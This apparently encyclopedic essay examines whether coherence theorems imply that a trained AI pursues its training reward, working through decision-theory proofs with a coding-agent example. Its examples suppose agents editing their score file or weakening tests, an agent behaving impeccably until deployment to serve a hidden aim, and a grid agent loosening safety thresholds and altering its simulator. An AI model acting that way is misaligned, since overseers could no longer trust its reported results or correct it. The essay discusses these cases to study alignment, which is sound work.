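# Do coherence theorems determine which goal a trained AI system pursues?

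## What is the difference between having some goal and having the training reward as a goal?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. They show that if an agent's choices satisfy a short list of consistency axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical quantity, which economists call utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. Writers on AI safety took an interest because the theorems seem to permit predictions about machines that nobody has built yet. If a very capable system will be consistent, the reasoning goes, it will maximize expected utility, and one can work out what a maximizer would do. The name is used loosely, and *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows what writers often credit these results with showing, that an agent who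 does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy dominates.

The claim that a capable agent maximizes something is different from the claim that it maximizes its training reward. Reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, makes the two easy to confuse. A program, a model or a person gives the system's behavior a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Someone who takes the coherence theorems to show that a capable agent maximizes something may then infer that it maximizes the reward, because training pushed the reward up.

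- The coherence claim: a coherent agent maximizes some utility function.
- The reward claim: an agent trained on a reward maximizes that reward.

Someone can accept the coherence claim in full and still reject the reward claim.

### A coding agent

Suppose a company trains a language model to write software. It gives the model a task, such as writing a function that sorts invoices by date, and a grader, here a simple program, runs tests on the model's code. The grader returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts thousands of tasks, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters to make the kinds of attempt that earned a 1 more likely. The situations the model encounters during training make up the training distribution. If every training task is in Python and the grader runs on a machine the model cannot access, then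 a task in Java is outside the training distribution, and so is a task where the model can edit the grader's files.

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When a test fails, the coding agent's policy might assign a 90 percent probability to rereading the error message and 10 percent to starting over.

The other terms come from decision theory. An outcome is a way things can turn out, such as the sorting function working, the function being broken, or the agent reporting that it could not do the task. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over them. If the agent picks the report over the broken function whenever it must have one or the other, it prefers the report. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, for instance 10 for a working function, 4 for the report and 0 for a broken function. These numbers matter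 when the agent is choosing between gambles. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves a broken function, its expected utility is 10p, so this agent makes the attempt when p is above 0.4 and files the report when p is below 0.4. The utilities 21, 9 and 1 would give the same threshold, so the size of a utility means little on its own.

### Why some utility function need not be the reward

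Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in compact form. Take an agent with preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

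where ω ranges over the outcomes. The function is unique up to rescaling: au + b serves as well as u, for any positive a.

The theorem takes an agent's preferences and returns a utility function that matches them. It doesn't refer to reward or to how the agent came by its preferences. One coding agent might rank outcomes by whether the code works, and another by the number the grader returns. Both can be perfectly consistent, and the theorem gives them different utility functions. The training reward is thus one of many candidates for u, and identifying it as the right one requires knowing what the particular agent prefers, which is the question in dispute. Levine makes the same distinction in a footnote, saying that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective utility function, especially where deployment differs from training, though one might expect it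 to.

The reward claim also does not imply the coherence claim. A system might pursue its training reward in nearly every situation and still have a few circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A utility function covers every outcome the agent has preferences about, but the reward exists only where a grader runs. Once the company ships the coding agent and stops training it, there is typically no reward. Someone who predicts that the agent will keep maximizing reward must then say what "reward" means. It could mean the number the old grader would have returned or whatever number is in a certain file, two numbers that were the same during training.

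### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

Textbook phrasing makes the slide from one claim to the other easy. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the goal in reinforcement learning is to learn a policy that maximizes long-term cumulative reward. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) writes the usual objective as

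$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

Here θ stands for the system's parameters, π for the policy they produce, τ for one complete run and R for the total reward of that run. The developers' training algorithm does the maximization by varying θ, and the policy is the result. The formula does not require the policy to hold any information about R.

So "goal" may mean the signal used in training. It may also mean a utility function that describes a system's behavior, whatever happens inside it. For example, a thermostat behaves as if it assigned the highest utility to a room at 20 degrees. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat now turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. That utility function describes the thermostat's behavior only while the equipment around it stays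 the same.

Finally, "goal" may mean a target that the system represents internally and uses to select its actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use for this. A rat learns its way to water in a maze, and then the experimenters move the water. If the rat gives up the old route after very little retraining, that is evidence that it represents a goal. A rat that keeps running the old route has a habit, though the two rats might have behaved the same way before the water moved.

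Abel and Ho also treat the reward function as a notation whose meaning lies in the ranking of policies it induces, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. On that account, a company that writes a reward function has written down a ranking of policies, but this does not settle whether the policy that emerges from training has the same ranking.

The claim that a trained system has the training reward as its goal has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, the system is a reward-seeker, meaning that it represents its grader or its reward and acts on beliefs about what will score well. The weaker form requires only that reward maximization describe the system's behavior, in deployment as well as in training. Much of the literature uses "motivation" in a way that fits the weaker form. For example, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement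 learning favors, treats a motivation as a device for predicting outputs from inputs and does not claim that anything resembling a motivation exists inside the network.

### Four goals and one action

That essay describes an agent much like the one above, except that its reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model (a trained model that grades the work). When the reward is only the number of tests passed, the agent's goal could be any of at least four. Each would give it a different reason to write a correct sorting function.

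| Candidate goal | Reason to write a correct function in training | If the deployed agent could edit the file that holds its score |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | The function then sorts the invoices | Leave the file alone, since editing it repairs no code |
| Passed tests | Correct code passes | Leave the score alone, but perhaps weaken the tests |
| A high score from the grader | The grader returns 1 when the tests pass | Edit the file |
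| A distant aim, for which it must first be deployed | The company deploys models that score well | Whatever serves the aim, which may well mean behaving impeccably for now |

The distant aim could be almost any goal that the agent can advance only after it is deployed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses paperclips, the field's standard example of an arbitrary goal. Such an agent seeks high scores only because a model that scores badly does not get deployed.

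The agreement in the middle column depends on the tests being correct and the agent being unable to tamper with the grader. If training included one faulty test that expected the invoices in the wrong order, an agent that cares only about working code would miss a reward that the other three would collect. Where both conditions hold throughout training, working code, passed tests and the distant aim are rival goals to reward, meaning that each leads to the same behavior as reward in every training situation. An agent may instead have a patchwork of narrower drives, one for each type of task, which together produce high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, explains that these differences matter because motivations that produce very similar or identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards.

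### Predicting behavior from the objective

Incentive analysis made this question pressing. It predicts a system's behavior by working out what an optimal policy for the system's objective would do. An early paper on it, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), opens with the premise that agents strive to optimize an objective function, and that this gives them incentives to learn about and influence their surroundings.

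Two years later Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made the method precise. The analyst draws a causal diagram with one node for the system's decision, one for its utility and others for relevant facts about the world. Their example is a recommender system that receives utility when users click. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, and it also affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. User opinion lies on such a path, so the recommender may try to change people's opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. One fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original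 tastes would predict, which removes the path through opinion.

This tool is attractive because it lets a designer spot an incentive for manipulation before training anything. But the formal definition of an incentive refers to what holds for all optimal policies. To predict an actual recommender's behavior from the diagram, one must also assume that training produces an optimal policy, or at least a system that aims at the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states this assumption explicitly: agents "maximize expected return by any means necessary."

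The reward claim does sometimes hold. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarize users with its early suggestions so that later suggestions catering to the polarization would succeed more reliably. The diagram would have predicted this. But the recommender used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action and favors the action with the highest estimate, so this is about the most favorable case for the claim. A language model trained with a reward need not contain any such estimate.

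Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish an incentive from a system's response to it. They say an incentive for a behavior exists if the behavior raises reward during training. The system may still not act on that incentive because of limited data, too little training, low capacity or a learning process that settled on a merely passable solution. They reserve "intent" for systems that one can understand as reasoning or planning about how a behavior affects some objective. That objective need not be the training reward, so a recommender rewarded for clicks could plan skillfully toward something else.

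The assumption that an agent pursues its training reward can matter a great deal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define their agent as one that executes the policy with the highest proxy reward, where the proxy is the developers' imperfect specification of what they want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the developers want. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that cared about working code would have no reason to alter the simulator. Marklund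 and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a system trained for a limited period and then deployed with frozen parameters is not explicitly optimizing such an objective, but they leave for future work whether it may behave as if it were.

Critics of the reward claim deny that we should expect training to give a system the training objective as its goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports their view that reward instills a collection of context-dependent habits and need not become something the system pursues. The distinction between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization is consistent with this view. In reward hacking, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains, an agent does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. In goal misgeneralization, a deployed agent pursues goals that conflict with those encoded in the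 training objective. If the reward claim held without exception, goal misgeneralization would not occur.

Defenders have replied in two ways. One reply appeals to coherence. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, but poorer, so competition may favor agents that look like maximizers. Levine gives a version of this argument, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a related one. The other reply appeals to optimization pressure. The simplest hypothesis, according to *Physics of RL*, is that any pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will grow during training.

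Neither reply shows that a trained system will have reward as its goal. Pressure toward coherence favors having some utility function, and a system that consistently values working code has one. Pressure toward whatever correlates with reward favors all four candidates in the coding example, because all four correlate with it. A defender of the reward claim needs a reason to expect reward in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers the reason that reward-seeking is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent with a distant aim has to work out that a good score leads to deployment and that deployment serves the aim, while a reward-seeker can skip those steps. This is a reason to expect reward rather than the distant aim, but a much weaker reason to expect reward rather than passing tests, which is just as simple a target. Redwood Research itself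 holds that the same two properties also make a variety of goals close to reward plausible.

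## What do coherence theorems prove about a consistent agent?

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. It owns A and has some cash. A trader offers it C in return for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B in return for C and a dollar, and then A in return for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both offers. It now owns A again and has three dollars less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat these trades until the agent runs out of cash.

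Such a series of trades is a money pump. The agent finds each trade acceptable, but together they leave it worse off by its own standards. In the example in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the goods are an apple, a pear and a quince. The agent prefers any fruit to none and can buy fruit with money, so losing money means losing fruit. An agent with no use for money would not be worse off by its own standards.

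No utility function describes the agent in this example. Such a function would have to make u(A) larger than u(B), u(B) larger than u(C), and u(C) larger than u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. The theorem that guarantees a utility function assumes more than the absence of such cycles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem has four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries.

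1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It always has a verdict.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. The cycle above violates this.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then a gamble between L and N is better than M when the chance of L is high enough, and worse than M when the chance of L is low enough. So N is never so bad that the agent refuses even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of L.
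4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero. What two gambles have in common makes no difference to the choice between them.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. As before, au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b.

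The proof derives the utilities from the agent's choices between gambles. The coding agent likes a working function best, a broken function least, and an honest report of failure somewhere in between. We assign the working function a utility of 1 and the broken one a utility of 0, then offer the agent a choice between the report and a gamble that yields a working function with probability p and a broken one otherwise. Continuity guarantees that the agent takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and the report when p is close to 0. Independence guarantees that raising p always makes the gamble better, so the agent switches at a single value of p. If it switches at 0.4, the report has a utility of 0.4.

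Independence also lets us replace the report in any lottery with the gamble that the agent considers just as good. Consider a lottery with a 50 percent chance of a working function, a 30 percent chance of a report and a 20 percent chance of a broken function. The agent likes it as much as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62 chance of a working function. Every lottery can be reduced to one such number, its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher number.

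The starting values of 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Starting from 10 and 0 would have given the report its earlier utility of 4. Once those two values are set, the agent's choices between gambles determine every other utility. For example, an agent that minded broken code less would have switched at a lower p.

### What Savage and the complete class theorem add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in a bet on dice. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which has its own axioms, derives both a probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function from the agent's choices. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that neither theorem mentions exploitation or dominated strategies.

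The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does involve dominance. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose a client asks the coding agent to sort invoices by date but doesn't say whether the oldest or the newest should come first. The utilities are 10 for the function the client wanted, 4 for a report and 0 for the wrong function. Guessing either order is worth 10 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, while filing a report is worth 4 either way. If the agent flips a coin to choose the order, its expected utility is 5 whatever the client wants, so the coin flip dominates the report.

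Also, no belief about the client would make the report the best policy, since one of the two guesses is always worth at least 5. If the report were worth 6, no policy would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for an agent that considered both orders equally likely. By the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability.

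The theorem supplies the probability distribution but takes the values 10, 4 and 0 as given. An agent that cared about its score would start with different values and arrive at different undominated policies. Dutch book arguments don't constrain what an agent wants at all. They show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, someone can sell it a set of bets that guarantees it a net loss.

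### Why the axioms exclude no utility function

The proof sketched above covers one direction of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks options the same way the agent does. The converse is that any agent that ranks options by expected utility satisfies the axioms. This is much easier to prove, and it is the direction that matters for the question of which goal a trained system has.

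Let u be any function that assigns a number to each outcome, and let U(L) be the expected value of u under lottery L. Suppose an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M).

- Its preferences are complete, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other.
- They are transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive.
- They are continuous. If U(L) > U(M) > U(N), the value of a gamble between L and N is pU(L) + (1 − p)U(N). This rises steadily from U(N) to U(L) as p goes from 0 to 1, so it is below U(M) for small p and above it for large p.
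- They satisfy independence. Mixing L and M with the same N gives two gambles whose values differ by p(U(L) − U(M)), which is positive whenever U(L) is greater than U(M).

The proof assumes nothing about u except that it returns numbers, so every utility function belongs to some perfectly coherent agent. We therefore cannot determine from the axioms alone which utility function a coherent agent has.

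Here are three utility functions the coding agent might have once it is deployed and can edit the file that holds its score.

| Outcome | Score in the file | Utility for an agent that wants a high score | Utility for an agent that wants working code | Utility for an agent that wants a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function, tests pass | 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Broken function, file edited | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
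| Honest report of failure | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Broken function, tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an honest attempt at the task has a 70 percent chance of success. The agent that wants a high score values the attempt at 0.7, editing the file at 1 and filing the report at 0, so it edits the file. The agent that wants working code values the attempt at 7, editing the file at 0 and filing the report at 4, so it makes the attempt. The agent that wants a low score values the three options at −0.7, −1 and 0, so it files the report. All three agents satisfy the four axioms, but each chooses a different action.

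A trader can't money-pump any of these agents either. Each accepts a trade only if the trade doesn't lower its expected utility, so a series of such trades can't leave it with lower expected utility than it started with. The third agent may give up reward at every opportunity for as long as it runs, but this isn't evidence of incoherence, because its utility function places no value on reward.

Training would be unlikely to produce an agent that behaved like the third one, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. This is a reasonable claim about training, but the axioms don't contain it. They describe how an agent's preferences fit together, and they apply equally to a language model, a hand-written program and a person. Any conclusion about the training reward therefore needs an added premise about training. The premise above removes the agent that wants a low score but doesn't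 separate the other two, which earn the same reward as long as the tests are sound and the file is out of reach.

The axioms themselves don't push an agent toward reward in particular, and AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that pressure toward coherence would push a muddled agent that way either. Its example is a creature that inconsistently buys or refuses a red ball when the price is between ten and fifteen blue balls. If the creature becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. On this view, becoming coherent mostly means wanting the same things with less internal conflict. A coding agent that cared haphazardly about working code would then come to care about it consistently, and the same would hold for an agent that cared haphazardly about its score.

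Similarly, the agent at the start of this section can remove its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, which leaves the ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each reversal saves the agent the same three dollars, so the money pump gives it no reason to choose one over another.

### Does a capable system have to satisfy the axioms?

The discussion so far assumes that a capable AI will be coherent. The usual argument for this is that agents who violate the axioms lose things they value, and highly capable agents will avoid such losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, mainly by challenging the completeness axiom.

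An agent with no preference between two things may be indifferent or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and an agent that has them doesn't have a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and the agent couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

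An agent with gaps seems open to exploitation. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of the others. It starts with A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with A, which it likes less than A+.

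But its preferences didn't require it to make these trades, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A+ for B, the agent refuses A and keeps the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every money pump that exploits gaps, without requiring it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent would avoid situations where every remaining option is worse than one it turned down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a similar result for a related rule, including for agents that face uncertainty.

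Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings popularized coherence arguments in AI safety, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. This would establish completeness and, combined with the complete class theorem, give a genuine coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object to the swap that completes the pump. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and suspected that Thornley's examples resembled a rock, which escapes domination only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas his agent prefers some options to others but, for some pairs, neither prefers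 one nor is indifferent.

Other commenters asked whether gaps would occur in practice. One found completeness reasonable and wanted to see a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it. Another offered three candidates:

- a system for which ranking everything would take too much computation;
- a system that imitates human preferences, including their gaps;
- a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

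Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes building such systems on purpose by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they don't resist shutdown.

Economists have long had doubts about completeness. Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark and then represents incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the family ranks it higher.

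Training on a numerical reward gives the grader a complete ranking, since any two numbers are comparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data used in alignment already forces people to pick a winner, even between answers they consider incomparable. But a complete ranking in the grader doesn't guarantee one in the trained system, for the same reason that the grader's goal need not be the system's goal.

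The commenter Charlie Steiner made what may be the best objection to Thornley's rule. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, and acts accordingly, may eventually look from the outside just like an agent with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. Also, when the agent meets choices it had not foreseen, its behavior fills in none of the missing preferences if those choices involve no new options, and never all of them if they do.

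Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also reaches a skeptical conclusion, but for different reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is to predict how an AI behaves. The axiom he objects to is continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The closest case is an agent that dreads some outcome so much that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of it, and just as much to avoid a 0.1 or 0.001 percent risk. The agent gets something it wants each time and never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish.

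Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation even where a money pump exists. To run one, a trader has to know about the flaw in the agent's preferences and control the goods being traded. A trader in that position often has easier methods, such as lying, which work just as well on a coherent agent. Coherence is also hard to achieve, because computing expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is intractable, and developers could put the same effort into improving the system in other ways.

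Company boards show that an exploitable decision-maker can do well under competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three form a board that decides by majority vote, the board has the same circular preferences as the agent that lost three dollars, yet companies still use majority votes. Bales therefore expects only that advanced systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, mainly in situations they are likely to meet.

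These disagreements don't affect the proof that the axioms exclude no utility function. If Yudkowsky is right that capable agents satisfy all four axioms, their goal could still be a high score, working code or a low score. If Thornley or Bales is right that capable agents may violate one or two axioms, even more kinds of agent are possible, because dropping a requirement doesn't rule out any agent that met it.

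Bales adds that we can't predict anything from the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility unless we restrict what its utility function can be. He suggests that asking what sort of goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than refining the formal model of how it decides.

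## Does maximizing some utility function rule out any behavior?

Any behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility unless the utility function is restricted in some way. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a short proof that every policy maximizes some utility function. The previous section showed the converse, that every utility function belongs to some coherent agent.

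The proof lets utility depend on the agent's whole history, the complete record of what it has observed and done so far. Take any policy, however strange. For each history h and each action a, define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no action ever pays more than 1, so the policy maximizes the total. (If the agent could prolong its run by departing from the policy, it might collect more points that way. The function then has to pay nothing after the first departure.)

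Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize expected utility and can't be exploited: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent whose action for each history was drawn at random. Assuming that the agent is intelligent doesn't rule out such behavior, because it might have an excellent model of how the world will unfold and never use it to choose an action. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a machine, but that constraint comes from what the builders want, not from expected utility maximization.

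Under this construction, the agent that paid three dollars to get back the good it started with also counts as a utility maximizer. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another in a cycle. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

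Shah concludes that many of the dangers people attribute to utility maximizers are really dangers of systems that are goal-directed in the ordinary sense or that explicitly maximize reward. Coherence doesn't imply either property.

### Two replies

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, accepted the proof but thought Shah was arguing against the wrong claim. Kosoy read Yudkowsky's writings as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Shah's twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim. Kosoy added that the conditional claim isn't very useful without further constraints on the utility function, which is close to Shah's view.

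Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected to the inference Shah's readers tend to draw. She argued that coherence may not rule out any behavior but can still make some behaviors much more likely than others. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences that actually produced its actions, not on whether an observer can rationalize them. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then by its own standards it has wasted a dollar a week and has a reason to change.

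This seems right, though it requires the system to contain something that can properly be called a preference, and Grace is unsure what that is. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. The reply helps only a little in determining which goal a system has, since a system that becomes coherent mostly keeps its earlier preferences, as in the red-ball example.

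### A theorem about final states

The other way to make coherence rule out some behavior is to restrict what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) does this in a setting simple enough to work through by hand. The world is always in one of several states. At each time step, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action based only on that state and the time. The state and action together determine the next state, with no element of chance. Utility depends only on the final state.

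Suppose the coding agent works in a folder that always holds exactly one of three things:

- A: a working function;
- B: an honest report of failure;
- C: a broken function with an edited score.

At each step the agent can leave the folder alone or replace its contents with either of the other two, so it can move from any state to any other in one step. The run ends after ten steps.

To find the best policy for given final values, we work backward. Let v(s) be the value of ending in state s, and let V_t(s) be the best final value the agent can still reach when it is in state s at time t. Then

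$$V_{10}(s)=v(s),\qquad V_t(s)=\max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where s′ ranges over the states the agent can reach from s in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

With values of 10 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, every state is worth 10 at step nine, because the agent can still write the working function with its last move. By the same reasoning, every state is worth 10 at all earlier steps. So an optimal agent must end with the working function, but it may spend the first nine steps deleting it and writing it again.

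An agent that always stays in its current state is acting optimally only if all three final states are worth the same. If it has a report (B) at step nine, it keeps the report even though it could switch to a working function (A), so B must be worth at least as much as A. If it has a working function, it keeps that even though it could switch to a report, so A must be worth at least as much as B. A and B are therefore worth the same, and the same argument applies to C. When all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the values don't rule out any behavior.

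| What the agent does at every step | What the final values must satisfy | Example of values for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | A = B = C | 5, 5, 5 |
| Always goes to A | A at least as high as B and as C | 10, 4, 0 |
| Always goes to C | C at least as high as A and as B | 0, 0, 1 |
| Stays in A or B, but goes from C to A | A = B, and both at least as high as C | 1, 1, 0 |

The general proof extends this to any number of states and to choices made long before the end. Suppose that at some time step the policy moves from one state to X and from another state to Y, although the agent could have reached either X or Y from both states. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, X must be worth at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as X, so V(X) = V(Y). Under an optimal policy, V(X) is the value of the final state the agent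 reaches from X, and likewise for Y. So if the paths from X and Y end in different final states, the inconsistency implies that those final states have equal values.

These equalities can combine. If one inconsistency forces A = B and another forces B = C, then A = C. If the equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for uniform values. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some non-uniform values. To find them, we can group the final states that must be equal, and rank one group above another when the policy chooses a state in the first over a state in the second. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because groups in a cycle would have to be equal and so would already be a single group. If we number the groups from worst to best, the policy is optimal for those numbers.

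So restricting utility to the end of the run does rule out some behavior. Shah's construction makes the agent that stays put a maximizer by assigning utility to each act of staying. Wentworth and Lorell don't allow this, and they say explicitly that the theorem fails without that restriction. If we give the agent 100 points each time it leaves the folder alone, staying put becomes optimal even with final values of 10, 4 and 0, because touching the folder once loses 100 points and the best final state is worth only 10. In their view, coherence constrains an agent that acts now for the sake of something far in the future, but it barely constrains one that cares about what it is doing at the moment.

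The proof involves no traders or bets, so it also avoids the objection that nobody will bother to run a money pump on an AI. It doesn't need perfect optimality either. If the policy always comes within a small ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistency implies that the two final values are within ε of each other. A modest extension would cover chance in how actions turn out, but the proof breaks down if the agent can't see the whole state, as is normal for any real system.

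### The theorem doesn't choose among final states

We want to be able to distinguish the agents in the second and third rows of the table, since one always leaves a working function and the other always leaves an edited score. Each is optimal for non-uniform values over final states, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Even for a single agent, the theorem leaves much about its preferences undetermined. For example, the behavior of the agent that always goes to A never shows whether it prefers to end with the report or the broken function.

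*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an earlier post by Wentworth, shows why more coherence would not determine which goal a system pursues. A player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it, choosing each time among four operations such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of holding 23 at one turn must equal the highest value among those four numbers at the next. This condition comes from the rules of the game, so it is the same whether the points reward large numbers, small numbers or primes. The points directly set the values only at the last step. One could test whether a trained system's learned value estimates satisfy such conditions. If they don't, the system isn't maximizing any utility function over final states. But two systems trained on opposite sets of points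 could both pass the test.

### What counts as a state

One commenter on the toy theorem accepted the mathematics but objected that the conclusion depends mostly on the restriction. The commenter argued that everyone agrees any system maximizes something, and that the worrying predictions come from assuming it maximizes a function of the sort of thing people care about. The commenter asked why a superintelligent system should come from that subset, and also pointed out that the classical theorems start with preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one assumes values over outcomes.

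Another commenter showed that what the theorem rules out depends on what a state includes. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A when it enters a building by the front door, and to prize room B when it enters by the side door. If the final state is just the room, the two rooms must be worth the same to the agent. But if the final state also includes the route, the agent may value having walked straight ahead, and its behavior is optimal for non-uniform values. Similarly, we could add a permanent log of every change to the coding agent's folder. An agent that values a short log will leave the folder unchanged, and will then count as maximizing utility over final states. If each state includes its full history, two different paths never lead to the same state, so the theorem no longer excludes any behavior of interest.

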